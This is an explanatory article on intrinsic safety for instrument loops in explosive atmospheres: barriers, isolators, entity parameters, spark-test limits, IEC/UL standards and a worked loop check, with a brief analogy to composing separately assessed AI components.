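# Entity parameters in intrinsic safety, and whether separately assessed AI components can be combined the same way

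## What is an intrinsically safe loop, and why are its parts certified separately?

Intrinsic safety protects electrical equipment in places where explosive gas may be present, such as refineries, chemical plants and coal mines. It keeps the electrical energy in a circuit so low that neither a spark nor a hot component can ignite the gas, even after parts of the circuit have failed. Most other methods surround ordinary equipment with something protective, such as a heavy housing that contains an explosion or pressurized clean air that keeps the gas out. Svacina and Larson, in a handbook from the equipment maker Turck, warn that the energy intrinsic safety permits will not run a motor or provide even minimal lighting. It is enough for most measuring instruments, which plants need in large numbers.

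At a hydrogen storage plant, for example, a pressure transmitter on the tank might send its measurements to a controller in a control room a few hundred metres away. A single pair of wires both powers the transmitter and carries its signal. The wires supply about 24 volts, and the transmitter signals the pressure by varying the current it draws, from 4 milliamps at the bottom of its range to 20 at the top. The controller, cable and transmitter form a circuit, which instrument engineers call a loop.

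In normal operation this loop handles less than half a watt, so the danger comes from faults. The controller runs on mains power, and a failure inside it could put mains voltage on the wires to the tank. A digger could crush the cable so that the two wires touch, or a component in the transmitter could fail and draw far more current than its designer intended.

So the loop has a fourth part, which usually sits in the safe area, between the controller and the cable. The simplest version is a Zener barrier, which consists of a fuse, voltage-clamping diodes and a resistor. If too high a voltage arrives from the controller, the diodes divert the fault current to earth, and the fuse blows before the diodes burn out. The resistor limits the current to the field. A galvanic isolator does the same job with no direct electrical connection between its two sides. The standards call barriers and isolators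 "associated apparatus" and the transmitter "intrinsically safe apparatus". A plainer name for the transmitter is "field device".

A controller in the safe area needs no explosion certificate if a barrier is in place. The plant can replace it with another model, provided that no voltage inside the new one exceeds Um, the maximum the barrier can withstand. This condition has caused some argument. Bossert (1987), in *Process Control in Hazardous Locations*, pointed out that most barriers of the time were rated at 250 volts, while an ordinary computer screen ran on about 12,000. Bossert, who managed the Canadian government's explosive atmospheres laboratory, knew of no case in which the high voltage had reached a barrier.

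### What can ignite the gas

FM Approvals' *Intrinsic Safety* defines the method by two effects, sparking and heating, and requires protection against both in normal and fault conditions. Sparks occur when a circuit closes or opens, such as when two wires touch, a terminal works loose, or a switch operates. Heat builds up when a fault drives power into a small component. For example, a resistor the size of a match head can become very hot from about a watt.

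An assessor has to check sparks and hot surfaces separately because a gas that one ignites easily may be harder to ignite with the other. Hydrogen ignites from a weaker spark than almost any other gas, but a surface must be hotter than 500 °C to ignite it. Ether vapour needs a stronger spark than hydrogen, but a surface below 200 °C can ignite it.

Low voltage and current are not enough to make a circuit safe in gas. British coal mines relied on them in the early twentieth century. To signal to the surface, a miner bridged two bare wires with a shovel or a metal bar, which rang a battery-powered bell. People thought the system was safe in gas because the voltage and current were so small. On October 14, 1913, an explosion at a mine in Glamorganshire, South Wales, killed 439 workers. Bossert attributes this explosion and another in 1912 to the bell circuits, but Svacina and Larson report that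 the investigators suspected an electrical spark and could not exclude falling rock. Whatever the cause, the inquiry into the bells exposed a flaw. A bell's coil stores energy in its magnetic field while current flows through it, and when the miner pulled the shovel away, that energy was released as a spark at the gap. Intrinsic safety began with work on safer bell circuits.

The coil has inductance. An inductance *L* carrying a current *I* stores energy ½*LI*² and releases it when the circuit breaks. A capacitance *C* charged to a voltage *V* stores ½*CV*² and releases it when the circuit closes. Transmitters have some of both, and so does any length of cable, which is why the cable counts as part of the loop and not just as a connection between parts.

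Because stored energy depends on the square of the voltage or current, doubling the voltage quadruples the energy in the same capacitance. Bossert said there are "no magic numbers" for a safe circuit, since the quantities depend on one another. A higher voltage reduces the capacitance the circuit can safely contain, and a higher current reduces the inductance.

The safe energy limit also depends on the gas. Mines have their own group, Group I, because their gas is mostly methane, and American mining rules limit a system there to less than 0.3 millijoules. For other industries, international standards sort gases into three groups. Propane and acetone belong to IIA, ethylene to IIB, and hydrogen and acetylene to IIC, the group that ignites most easily. The boundaries are based on measurements of the current needed to ignite each gas. According to *Classified Areas and Electrical Safety Measures*,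 a IIC gas ignites at no more than 0.45 times the current that methane needs, a IIB gas at between 0.45 and 0.80 times, and a IIA gas only above 0.80 times. The transmitter on the hydrogen tank therefore needs a IIC certificate. Equipment with that certificate may also be used in IIB and IIA areas, but equipment certified only for IIA or IIB may not be used in IIC areas.

The level of protection is based on how many faults a circuit can have and still be safe. A circuit at level ia stays safe with two faults at once, at level ib with one, and at level ic only while nothing has failed. Level ia is for places where gas is present all the time or for long periods. Only failures inside the equipment count as faults, and the assessor excludes a few kinds of component that are reliable enough to trust. Damage to the field wiring does not count as a fault because, as Bossert explains, the assessor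 assumes from the start that the external wires may short together, short to earth or break, whichever is worst, and then adds the faults.

### From approved systems to approved parts

Intrinsic safety was used mostly in mines until the 1950s. It then spread to other industries with good results, though Svacina and Larson recall that each application took a lot of engineering. In the United States, Factory Mutual, a testing organisation with roots in industrial insurance, began to approve intrinsically safe equipment in 1964. Factory Mutual based its requirements on a recommended practice from the Instrument Society of America (ISA) and on data from European test agencies with longer experience, according to Miller (1973) in *Factory Mutual Approval or Intrinsically Safe Electrical Equipment*.

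Under the early standards of the 1960s, American laboratories approved whole systems, as Calder, Snyder and Burr (2018) describe in *Intrinsically Safe Systems*. A laboratory examined a particular transmitter together with a particular power source, and its approval covered only that combination. If a plant wanted to replace either one with a different model, somebody had to submit the new combination for evaluation.

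Approving each combination as a system was reasonable at first, since the danger lies in the combination, but it scaled badly. With twenty barriers and fifty transmitters on the market, there are a thousand possible pairs, and every new transmitter adds twenty more. Products also changed faster than approvals could follow. Calder and colleagues point to electronic components becoming obsolete. When a manufacturer can no longer buy a part and has to substitute another, every system approval that includes the device comes into question.

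American specialists answered with the entity concept. A laboratory examines each piece of apparatus as a separate entity and assigns it a short list of limits, called entity parameters. For a barrier, these include the highest voltage and current it can deliver under the specified faults (Uo and Io) and the most capacitance and inductance that may be connected to it (Co and Lo). For a field device, they include the highest voltage and current it can safely receive (Ui and Ii) and the capacitance and inductance at its terminals (Ci and Li). The loop's designer adds the cable's capacitance and inductance to the device's, compares the two lists, and accepts the combination if no limit is exceeded.

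Nobody has to examine the barrier and transmitter together, which is what is new about the approach. *Entity concept*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, defines the idea as one that allows the connection of apparatus "not specifically examined in such a combination". The barrier and the transmitter can come from competing manufacturers who have never shared drawings. With separate certificates, the twenty barriers and fifty transmitters need seventy evaluations, and adding a fifty-first transmitter takes one more. The comparison shows only whether the loop is safe. Svacina and Larson add that a loop that passes may still not work, for instance because too little voltage reaches the transmitter.

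Bossert credits the Zener barrier with making separate certification possible. A laboratory can certify a power source without knowing what it will be connected to only if there is a firm limit on the source's output. A barrier sets that limit whatever controller is behind it, as long as the voltage applied to the barrier doesn't exceed Um. Because the limit then depends only on the barrier, the laboratory can state it on the barrier's certificate.

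It is hard to establish when Factory Mutual and Underwriters Laboratories (UL), another large American testing body, first approved equipment on this basis. Calder and colleagues place the change after the system approvals of the 1960s but give no date. The concept was in use by March 1987, when Bossert explained to a seminar in Winnipeg how to recognise it. He said that equipment has entity approval if the manufacturer's control drawing, the document that states the permitted connections, lists electrical limits for the other device instead of catalogue numbers. Canada then used the concept "to a limited extent", and he expected its use to grow. ISA published a guide to the method, *Intrinsically Safe System Assessment Using the Entity Concept*, in 1995. Most barriers and field devices on the market now carry entity parameters, according to Control Design's *How intrinsic safety aims to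 protect low energy systems or signals*.

In 2018, when Calder and colleagues wrote about American coal mining, the Mine Safety and Health Administration still evaluated interconnected devices as one system, and a change to any of them required a new evaluation. Calder and colleagues wanted the agency to accept the international standards, including the entity concept, and argued that miners would be at least as well protected.

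### Which standard covers what

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) divides the subject among several parts of its 60079 series. Part 11, IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023), now in its seventh edition, covers the construction and testing of apparatus. It applies to field devices and also to barriers and isolators, even those in a safe area, because the safety of the circuit in the gas depends on them. IEC 60079-25 covers the loop as a whole, including how to show that a particular barrier, cable and transmitter are safe together and how to record the reasoning in a descriptive system document. IEC 60079-14 covers the choice of equipment for each area of the plant and its installation.

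The United States has two apparatus standards. UL's *Standard for Intrinsically Safe Apparatus and Associated Apparatus* (2022), known as UL 913 and now in its eighth edition, serves the older American classification, in which the most dangerous areas are "Division 1". UL 60079-11 is the American version of the IEC text. *Standards Update Notice* (2026), issued in May by the testing company Intertek, announces a seventh edition of UL 60079-11 to replace the one from 2013, effective January 30, 2029. Canada's version changes with it. For some years, a designer may well have to match a barrier certified to one edition with a transmitter certified to another.

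Article 504 of the National Electrical Code governs installation in the United States. It mainly requires electricians to install the apparatus according to the control drawing, whose number must appear on the apparatus. Calder and colleagues trace these drawings to the early days of the entity concept, when the testing laboratories required them. The Code later extended the requirement to every intrinsically safe system, including those a laboratory has approved as a whole.

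AI systems are also assembled from parts that different organisations have assessed separately. A company building an assistant for its customers may take a language model from one supplier, a search tool from another and a payment service from a third, then let the model operate the other two. Each supplier has tested its own product, usually without knowing what the builder would connect to it. There are too many combinations to test each one, which was also the problem with system approval in the 1960s, and the parts change far more often than pressure transmitters do. The builder might instead show that the whole system is safe by comparing a few limits that each supplier publishes, but only if something at the boundary between two parts can be measured and capped, as voltage and current can in a loop.

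## How do barriers, isolators and field devices get their limits?

Most of the limits on a barrier's certificate follow from two component values and Ohm's law. Suppose the hydrogen plant uses a Zener barrier with diodes that hold the output to 28 volts and a 300-ohm resistor, a common choice for 24-volt transmitter loops. Its limits are Uo = 28 V, Io = 93 mA, Po = 0.65 W, Co = 83 nF and Lo = about 4 mH. The first three describe what the barrier can deliver. Co and Lo also depend on the gas and come from spark experiments.

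### Inside a Zener barrier

Current from the controller passes through the fuse, then past the diodes, which connect the wire to earth, and then through the resistor to the field. In normal operation the diodes carry almost no current. If the voltage rises too high, they conduct the excess current to earth, so the resistor never has more than 28 volts across it.

A fuse can pass somewhat more than its rated current without blowing, and the diodes have to survive that current. IEC tells assessors to assume that 1.7 times the rated current flows indefinitely. For a 50-milliamp fuse, that is 85 milliamps. At 28 volts, a diode carrying that current dissipates 2.4 watts. A component on which safety depends may run at no more than two-thirds of its rating, so the diode needs a rating of about 3.6 watts.

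A much larger current flows in the instant before the fuse blows. A 250-volt mains supply peaks at 354 volts. If the cold fuse has a resistance of 10 ohms and nothing else limits the current, 35 amps reach the diodes. The manufacturer has to show that the diodes survive this, from published ratings or by a test. In the test, a diode takes at least five pulses of the full current, each lasting as long as the fuse takes to open, and its voltage must not shift by more than 5%. The fuse must also be able to interrupt whatever current the supply can drive, normally 1,500 amps for mains of up to 250 volts. Um is the highest voltage at which all these requirements are met.

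Replacing a blown fuse with a larger one would invalidate these calculations, so the manufacturer has to seal the barrier in resin or in a case that nobody can open and reuse.

If a diode fails as a short circuit, it connects the wire to earth and the output drops to almost nothing, which stops the loop but is safe. If it fails open, it no longer limits the voltage. The circuit diagrams in Pepperl+Fuchs' *Type of Protection “Intrinsic Safety”*, a guide from a maker of barriers and isolators, show three diodes in parallel for level ia, two for ib and one for ic, so that one still works after the permitted number of faults. IEC accepts two diodes at level ia if the manufacturer heats every diode to 150 °C for two hours, puts it through the pulse test and checks its voltage before and after. The assessor then assumes that only one of the two can fail.

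Uo is the highest voltage the diodes might allow. The assessor uses the top of the manufacturing tolerance, so a diode sold as 10 volts plus or minus 10% counts as 11 volts. If the diodes differ, the assessor uses the one with the highest voltage, because the others may have failed. A barrier with a Uo of 28 volts therefore contains diodes with a somewhat lower nominal voltage, and its nominal margin above a 24-volt supply is less than 4 volts.

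The barrier has several diodes but only one resistor. Pepperl+Fuchs say that one highly reliable resistor is enough but don't give the reasons, which are in IEC's rules on component failure. The assessor assumes that the resistor can fail open but never short if it runs at no more than two-thirds of its rating and is either a film type or a wire-wound type whose wire cannot unwind when it breaks. An open resistor passes no current. The assessor also assumes that the resistance stays within tolerance, so 300 ohms has to be the lowest value the tolerance allows. With the output shorted, the resistor dissipates 2.6 watts, so it needs a rating of at least 3.9 watts.

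The diodes hold the wire to 28 volts above earth, so the clamp depends on a sound earth connection. The connections IEC accepts include two separate copper wires of at least 1.5 mm² each, or a single wire of at least 4 mm². The plant is responsible for maintaining the connection.

### Voltage, current and power

If the two field wires touch, only the resistor limits the current, so Io = 28 V / 300 Ω = 93 mA.

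It would be natural to multiply 28 volts by 93 milliamps and get 2.6 watts, but the barrier cannot deliver its highest voltage and its highest current at once. At 28 volts no current flows. At 93 milliamps the wires are touching and there is no voltage between them. In between, the voltage falls in a straight line as the current rises, *U* = *Uo* − *IR*, and engineers call a source of this kind linear. The power depends on the resistance across the output:

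| Resistance across the output | Voltage | Current | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (wires touching) | 0 V | 93 mA | 0 W |
| 100 Ω | 7 V | 70 mA | 0.49 W |
| 300 Ω | 14 V | 47 mA | 0.65 W |
| 900 Ω | 21 V | 23 mA | 0.49 W |
| Infinite (wires apart) | 28 V | 0 mA | 0 W |

The power is *UoI* − *RI*², which is greatest when *I* = *Uo*/(2*R*), half the short-circuit current. The voltage is then also half its maximum, and the resistance outside the barrier equals the resistance inside it, as the maximum power transfer theorem states. The maximum power is therefore Po = (Uo/2) × (Io/2) = Uo × Io / 4 = 0.65 W.

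IEC gives two example labels for associated apparatus, one with 24 volts and 150 milliamps and the other with 36 volts and 100 milliamps. Both have a Po of 0.9 watts, exactly a quarter of the voltage multiplied by the current. A Po well above a quarter of that product is a sign that the source is not linear.

### Isolators and electronic limits

A galvanic isolator blocks the fault current, so it does not need an earth connection to divert it. Power crosses the isolator through a transformer, and the signal crosses through another transformer or as light between two components in a sealed package.

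Safety now depends on the insulation. The designer may place the transformer's windings side by side, on separate legs of the core, or one over the other with solid insulation between them. The designer may also put an earthed copper screen between the windings, in which case the isolator does use an earth. The manufacturer must test the insulation of every mains transformer at 1,500 volts or more between the winding that feeds the field and the others. To test the design, a laboratory also overloads the transformer with 1.7 times the fuse's rated current for at least six hours, lets it cool and tests the insulation again. Magnetic and capacitive signal isolators may leak no more than 50 microamps.

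On the field side, an isolator can limit its output with diodes and a resistor, like a barrier, and the same arithmetic gives Uo, Io and Po. But the resistor uses up voltage that the transmitter may need. At 20 milliamps, a 300-ohm resistor drops 6 volts. Some isolators therefore limit the current with a transistor circuit, which drops little voltage until the current reaches the limit and then keeps the current from rising further.

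Such a source can give nearly its full voltage at nearly its full current. With a Uo of 28 volts and an Io of 93 milliamps, it could deliver up to 2.6 watts, four times as much as the barrier, even though both certificates would show the same voltage and current. The ignition tables for linear sources do not cover it, so the laboratory has to use other curves or test the circuit, and a loop with several such sources needs special treatment.

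A transistor circuit also takes time to react, so if the field wires touch, the current overshoots the limit until the circuit responds. The laboratory has to assess this overshoot separately from the steady output. At levels ia and ib, the limit must not depend on software either. IEC has the assessor assume that any programmable chip has failed, and this failure doesn't count toward the two faults allowed for at ia or the one at ib.

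### How spark tests set Co and Lo

Laboratories test whether a circuit can ignite a gas by making the circuit spark in that gas many times. The spark test apparatus is a small chamber in which four tungsten wires, each 0.2 mm thick, scrape across a slotted cadmium disc. The wires and disc act as a switch, closing the circuit when a wire touches the disc and opening it when the wire leaves. The chamber contains the test gas, which for group IIC is air with 21% hydrogen.

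A direct-current circuit passes if nothing ignites in 400 turns of the wire holder, which take five minutes and make about 1,600 sparks. Before and after each series, the laboratory checks that the apparatus is sensitive enough by connecting a 24-volt circuit with a 95-millihenry coil carrying 30 milliamps. This circuit must ignite the hydrogen within 440 turns.

A laboratory does not need to repeat this test for each simple barrier, because IEC publishes curves and tables drawn from many such tests. The first table gives the permitted current for a circuit with no significant capacitance or inductance. For hydrogen at 28 volts, it is 120 milliamps, including the safety factor. The barrier's current of 93 milliamps is within this limit, and its resistor could be as low as 233 ohms and still meet it. The limit falls steeply as voltage rises, from 900 milliamps at 15 volts to 101 at 30.

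The tables are based on the probability of ignition, so they are not a guarantee. IEC warns that a circuit within their limits may still ignite the gas in the test apparatus, and that one outside them may pass. It still lets assessors rely on the tables because the sensitivity of the apparatus varies and the tables average over many tests.

Co comes from a second table, which gives a limit of 83 nanofarads for 28 volts and group IIC. This limit includes a safety factor of 1.5 on voltage, so without the factor the table gives the same 83 nanofarads at 42 volts. In ethylene, a IIB gas, the same barrier could have up to 650 nanofarads connected to it.

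Designers have to look Co up in this table because no single energy limit would produce its values. Without the safety factor, the table permits 20 microfarads at 10 volts in hydrogen, which store 1,000 microjoules, but only 0.272 microfarads at 28 volts, which store 107. More energy is permitted at the lower voltage probably because the contacts almost touch before a spark can form, and cold metal that close absorbs much of the heat.

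Lo is simpler, because over much of its range the curve for inductive circuits does follow a constant energy, 40 microjoules for group IIC. For example, the lowest current that ignites the gas with a 100-millihenry coil is 28.3 milliamps, at which the stored energy, ½*LI*², is 40 microjoules. Multiplying the barrier's Io by the safety factor of 1.5 gives 140 milliamps, and solving ½*L* × (0.14 A)² = 40 µJ gives an Lo of 4.1 millihenries. A certificate may show a little less, since the curve departs from constant energy when the inductance is small and the current high.

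Pepperl+Fuchs lists a minimum ignition energy of 19 microjoules for hydrogen, about half the IEC figure. The lower figure is the smallest amount of stored energy that ignites the gas when a capacitor discharges under set test conditions, while the higher one comes from breaking an inductive circuit in the spark test apparatus.

Some certificates also give a ratio, Lo/Ro, which is useful for long cables because a cable's resistance grows with its inductance and reduces the current. If the cable has *k* henries for each ohm, the energy it stores, with the safety factor, is ½*kR* × (1.5*Uo* / (300 + *R*))². This is greatest when the cable's resistance *R* is also 300 ohms, just as the power was. Setting that maximum equal to 40 microjoules gives *k* = 54 microhenries per ohm, the same as IEC's formula. A cable with a lower ratio stays under the 40-microjoule limit at any length.

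The laboratory normally works out Co and Lo separately, as if the loop contained only capacitance or only inductance. A loop with a substantial amount of both needs more care.

### Where the safety factors are

Uo and Io are worst-case values with no safety factor added, so the 28-volt barrier can actually deliver 93 milliamps. The laboratory applies the safety factor of 1.5 when it compares the circuit with the ignition data. Co and Lo therefore already include it, and a designer who uses them does not need to apply it again.

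Because stored energy depends on the square of voltage or current, a factor of 1.5 on either is a factor of 2.25 on energy. Without this factor, the barrier's Lo would be 9.2 millihenries instead of 4.1. The 1988 edition of UL 913 required a factor of only 1.5 on energy, which is 1.22 on voltage or current. With the same 40 microjoules, the barrier's Lo would have been about 6.1 millihenries. An older American certificate may therefore permit a longer cable than an international one for the same electronics, but with a smaller safety margin.

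The factor also depends on the number of faults. For levels ia and ib, IEC requires a factor of 1.5 with no faults or one. Level ia also requires 1.0 with two faults, so the circuit must still be safe but needs no extra margin. Level ic requires 1.0.

In a spark test, the laboratory can apply the safety factor by fitting a smaller resistor, which raises the current, or by raising the voltage on a capacitor. If neither is practical, it can leave the circuit unchanged and use a gas that ignites more easily. For group IIC, this gas is hydrogen with extra oxygen, which the standard coil circuit ignites at 20 milliamps instead of 30. IEC accepts all these methods, though it acknowledges that they are not exactly equivalent.

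### How a field device gets its limits

A laboratory that assesses a transmitter does not know which barrier will feed it. The manufacturer therefore proposes values for Ui, Ii and Pi, and the laboratory treats them as the limits of the worst source the device will be connected to. The device has to stay safe with any voltage, current and power up to those values at its terminals. A bench power supply set to 28 volts, with a 300-ohm resistor in series, can stand in for the barrier above and every other barrier with the same limits. The laboratory then puts faults into the device and checks for dangerous sparks and hot surfaces.

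High limits let a customer choose from more barriers, but they make the device harder to design. Pi depends mostly on heat, because the assessor generally assumes that a faulty chip turns all the power that can reach it into heat. In an example from Pepperl+Fuchs, a Pi of 360 milliwatts is the most power the device can receive and still meet its temperature class. For class T4, which generally limits surfaces to 135 °C, IEC accepts wiring and circuit-board tracks that dissipate up to 1.3 watts at room temperatures of up to 40 °C. A specimen label for a T4 transducer also has a Pi of 1.3 watts, twice what the 28-volt barrier can deliver.

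IEC requires the assessor to consider any combination of short and open circuits between a chip's pins, with the connected capacitors and inductors in the worst arrangement. It rules out analysis based on failure rates, so the assessor may not dismiss a dangerous failure as unlikely. If a transmitter has a dozen chips, the assessor may have to account for a great deal of capacitance.

Ci and Li are therefore effective values. They include only the capacitance and inductance that a spark at the terminals could draw on with the device's internal protection taken into account, not the total inside the device. A transmitter may contain several microfarads, far more than the 83 nanofarads the barrier permits, and still have a Ci of a few nanofarads.

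One way to do this is to put diodes in series with the terminals, which let current in to charge the capacitors but not back out. At level ia a designer needs three in series, because two may fail. Another way is to put a resistor in series with the capacitor to slow its discharge. For resistors above 40 ohms, the assessor may multiply the capacitance by 1 / (1 + *R*/28), so one microfarad behind 1,000 ohms counts as 27 nanofarads. The resistor must be of the same trustworthy kind as the barrier's, and the point where it joins the capacitor must be well separated from all other conductors, because a short circuit around the resistor would expose the full capacitance.

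The stored energy could still make a spark inside the device, so the designer has to keep it safe there too or embed the components in resin, where gas cannot reach them. Inductors are treated similarly. In a filter with two coils on one core, for example, the magnetic fields of the outgoing and returning currents largely cancel. If the filter meets the conditions, only the remaining inductance counts towards Li.

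### What the 2023 edition changed

The 2023 edition of IEC 60079-11 does not change the arithmetic for a resistor-limited barrier. Several of its changes affect how manufacturers determine the limits for other equipment, or what the limits mean. The additions include the resistor formula for Ci and the tests for two-coil filters.

At level ic, the laboratory now considers faults in the device only when assessing sparks and calculating Uo, Io, Ci and Li. It determines Po and Pi in normal operation. The same Po therefore provides less assurance on an ic certificate than on an ia certificate, where it accounts for faults.

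Two changes concern Um. A fuse may now have a breaking capacity below 1,500 amps if the instructions state the highest current the supply may be able to deliver. IEC also clarified how to treat a connection meant only for low-voltage equipment. A data port, for example, may have a Um of 250 volts between the port and the field circuit but a maximum of 6 volts between any two of its own pins. The certificate must state that condition.

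Catalytic gas sensors, which detect gas by burning a little of it on a treated surface, can no longer rely on intrinsic safety in group IIC, which includes hydrogen. Tests showed that the catalyst can ignite hydrogen with no electrical stimulus, so limiting voltage or current would not prevent ignition.

Brief transients may now take the voltage, current and power at the terminals above the stated values, and the same applies to the voltage on the Um side. This change affects the meaning of the limits more than any other in the edition. The edition also permits transistor current limiting at level ia. Overshoot is unavoidable with this kind of limiting, and the manufacturer calculates Uo and Io from the steady output, ignoring the peak.

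The overshoot must still be safe. The laboratory can test it in gas or measure the energy it releases, which for group IIC must not exceed 20 microjoules, half the energy used to set Lo. At level ia, if the transistor is in series with the output, all the energy released during the overshoot counts. For other circuits, only the energy above the permitted steady power counts. The 2006 edition of the IEC standard included a transient energy test only as information, but the test is now a formal part of the standard.

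A designer who compares Io with Ii is therefore comparing steady values. Neither includes the overshoot, so the designer has to trust that the source's laboratory dealt with it. The field device's laboratory also doesn't have to show that the protective semiconductors would survive a brief excess over Ui. This seems reasonable for an event that may last microseconds, but the IEC notes that information on how likely such transients are to ignite gas is limited, and that future editions may permit less energy.

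## How is a loop checked from the certificates?

To check a loop, a designer needs the barrier's certificate, the transmitter's certificate and some figures for the cable. The arithmetic takes a few minutes. Pepperl+Fuchs advises doing it during planning, because a mismatch found at plant start-up causes costly delays. The procedure below is for the usual arrangement of one barrier or isolator feeding one field device.

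### Does the equipment suit the area?

Before comparing limits, the designer confirms that the barrier and the transmitter both suit the place where they will work. For the hydrogen tank, both need a IIC certificate. The barrier needs one even though it sits in the safe area, because its output runs into the gas. A barrier's certificate often lists a separate Co and Lo for each gas group. A designer who read the IIB figures by mistake would allow 650 nanofarads of capacitance on the 28-volt barrier instead of 83.

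The level of protection also has to match the area. International standards divide hazardous areas into zones by how often gas is present. Zone 0, where gas is present all the time or for long periods, requires level ia. Zone 1, where it is present occasionally during normal operation, accepts ia or ib. Zone 2, where it is present rarely and briefly, accepts ia, ib or ic. A loop takes the lower level of its two parts. An ia transmitter on an ib barrier makes an ib loop, as IEC explains, and so does an ib transmitter on an ia barrier, so neither combination is acceptable in Zone 0.

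The temperature class matters only for equipment in the hazardous area, so a barrier in a control room does not need one. The classes run from T1, which allows surfaces of up to 450 °C, to T6, which allows only 85 °C. The designer has to check the class separately from the gas group. Hydrogen and carbon disulfide are both IIC gases, but hydrogen needs only T1 and carbon disulfide needs T6. A transmitter marked IIC T4 is suitable for hydrogen but could ignite carbon disulfide. The class applies only within a certain range of surrounding temperatures, normally −20 to +40 °C. A tank in a colder or hotter place needs a transmitter with a wider range on its certificate.

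Finally, if the certificate number ends in an X, the designer reads the special conditions. Pepperl+Fuchs mention limits on surrounding temperature and precautions against static electricity. For example, a transmitter with a plastic cover might come with a requirement to wipe it only with a damp cloth. Comparing the electrical limits would not reveal this kind of problem.

### The five comparisons

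The designer then compares the two certificates, adding the cable's capacitance (Cc) and inductance (Lc) to the transmitter's:

- **Uo ≤ Ui.** A higher voltage could break down the insulation or the components that keep the transmitter safe. It would also charge the transmitter's internal capacitors further than its laboratory assumed.
- **Io ≤ Ii.** A higher current would store more energy in the transmitter's coils and could overload its protective components.
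- **Po ≤ Pi.** More power could heat a faulty component beyond the temperature class.
- **Ci + Cc ≤ Co.** With more capacitance, the spark when two wires touch could ignite the gas.
- **Li + Lc ≤ Lo.** With more inductance, the spark when a wire breaks could ignite the gas.

The voltage, current and power comparisons check that the transmitter stays within the conditions its laboratory assumed. The capacitance and inductance comparisons do the same for the barrier, whose laboratory assumed that the connected capacitance and inductance would not exceed Co and Lo. If all five hold, each laboratory's conclusion applies to this loop.

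American certificates may use different symbols. Control Design gives the equivalents as Voc and Isc for the barrier's voltage and current, Vmax and Imax for the transmitter's, and Ca and La for the permitted capacitance and inductance.

A field device's certificate sometimes omits one or more of the limits. IEC notes that a single parameter is occasionally enough to specify a device's safety, and the missing ones are then irrelevant. For example, a device might be safe at any current as long as the voltage stays below Ui. The designer should still confirm from the certificate or the manufacturer that this is why the limits are missing.

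Published examples can contain errors. The guide from Pepperl+Fuchs prints the current comparison as "Io ≤ Pi", which compares a current with a power. In its worked example, the same level switch has an Ii of 25 milliamps in one table and 52 in the next. The source in the example delivers only 13 milliamps, so the loop passes either way, but a designer who used the 52-milliamp figure could approve a 40-milliamp source for a device that can accept only 25. A chart in the guide also puts the boundary for class T4 at 145 °C instead of 135 °C.

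A designer should therefore take the rules from the standard and the limits from the certificates of the actual products. The standards need corrections too. IEC issued a corrigendum to the 2023 apparatus standard in May 2026, so it is worth checking that a copy includes it.

### A worked example

Suppose the 28-volt, 300-ohm barrier feeds a transmitter with a Ui of 30 volts, an Ii of 120 milliamps, a Pi of 0.9 watts, a Ci of 5 nanofarads and an Li of 10 microhenries. The transmitter is invented, but its values are realistic. The cable is 300 metres long, and the designer uses the default values of 200 nanofarads and 1 millihenry per kilometre.

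| | From the barrier | From the transmitter and cable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Uo = 28 V | Ui = 30 V | Pass |
| Current | Io = 93 mA | Ii = 120 mA | Pass |
| Power | Po = 0.65 W | Pi = 0.9 W | Pass |
| Capacitance | Co = 83 nF | Ci + Cc = 5 + 60 = 65 nF | Pass |
| Inductance | Lo = 4.1 mH | Li + Lc = 0.01 + 0.3 = 0.31 mH | Pass |

The loop passes, and Co and Lo apply in full because the transmitter's own inductance is so small.

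The cable route may not be settled early in a project. Control Design suggests either assuming a slightly longer cable than expected or calculating the longest cable that would pass. The transmitter's 5 nanofarads leave 78 for the cable, which is enough for 78 / 200 = 0.39 kilometres, or 390 metres. The inductance would allow about 4.1 kilometres, so capacitance sets the limit. A 500-metre cable would fail with a total of 105 nanofarads.

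This agrees with a rule of thumb from Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, that cable values are a problem only beyond 400 metres, in Zones 0 and 1, with IIC gases. For ethylene, a IIB gas, the barrier's limit would allow 3.2 kilometres of cable. Whether the rule holds also depends on the barrier and the transmitter. If the transmitter had a Ci of 40 nanofarads, the cable limit in hydrogen would fall to 215 metres.

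Suppose the plant buys a different transmitter with the same limits except for a Pi of 0.6 watts. The voltage, current, capacitance and inductance still pass, but the loop fails on power because the barrier can deliver 0.65 watts. The transmitter's low consumption in normal operation does not change this result, because Pi allows for faults.

A barrier with a larger resistor would solve the problem. At 28 volts, a 330-ohm resistor reduces Po to 0.59 watts and Io to 85 milliamps. The designer would then repeat the comparison using the limits on the new barrier's certificate.

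The power comparison was redundant for the original transmitter and this barrier. A linear source's Po is a quarter of Uo × Io, and a quarter of the transmitter's limits of 30 volts times 120 milliamps is exactly its power limit of 0.9 watts. Any linear barrier within the transmitter's voltage and current limits is therefore also within its power limit. An isolator with a transistor limiter could match the barrier's voltage and current and still fail, because its power could reach 2.6 watts. The designer needs to make all five comparisons because it is easy to overlook which kind of source is in use.

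### Where the cable values come from

IEC allows the designer to take a cable's capacitance and inductance from the manufacturer's figures, measure them on a sample, or use the default values.

Manufacturer's figures usually allow a longer cable than the default figures do. If the cable on the hydrogen tank had only 100 nanofarads per kilometre, the limit would double from 390 to 780 metres. However, IEC requires the manufacturer's worst values, and Control Design notes that data sheets are likely to give nominal ones. A designer whose cable is close to the limit should ask the manufacturer for the maximum, because a reel of cable may exceed the nominal figure.

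Measurement is useful in an old plant, where a cable may already be buried and its maker unknown. The sample measured has to be the same type as the installed cable.

The defaults apply to conventional cables with two or three cores, with or without a screen. They require no information from the manufacturer and are often good enough for a short cable. In the worked example, they leave 18 nanofarads to spare at 300 metres, so better figures would not change the result. Many American control drawings also include typical values for a twisted pair, according to Control Design.

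The cable's insulation must also withstand a test at 500 volts AC or twice the circuit's voltage, whichever is higher, and each strand of wire in the hazardous area must be at least 0.1 millimetres thick. If the plant fits a lightning surge protector, the protector's capacitance and inductance count towards the totals.

For inductance, the designer can compare the cable's ratio of inductance to resistance with the Lo/Ro on the barrier's certificate instead of adding up the cable's inductance. A cable that passes this test can be any length as far as inductance is concerned. The ratio covers only the cable, so the test is suitable when the field device's own inductance is negligible.

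A designer can calculate the ratio by dividing the default inductance by the manufacturer's figure for resistance. A pair of copper wires of 1.5 mm² has a resistance of about 24 ohms per kilometre, out and back, so its ratio is 42 microhenries per ohm. For currents of up to 3 amps, IEC also accepts a default of 30 microhenries per ohm. The 28-volt barrier permits up to 54, so the cable passes with either figure.

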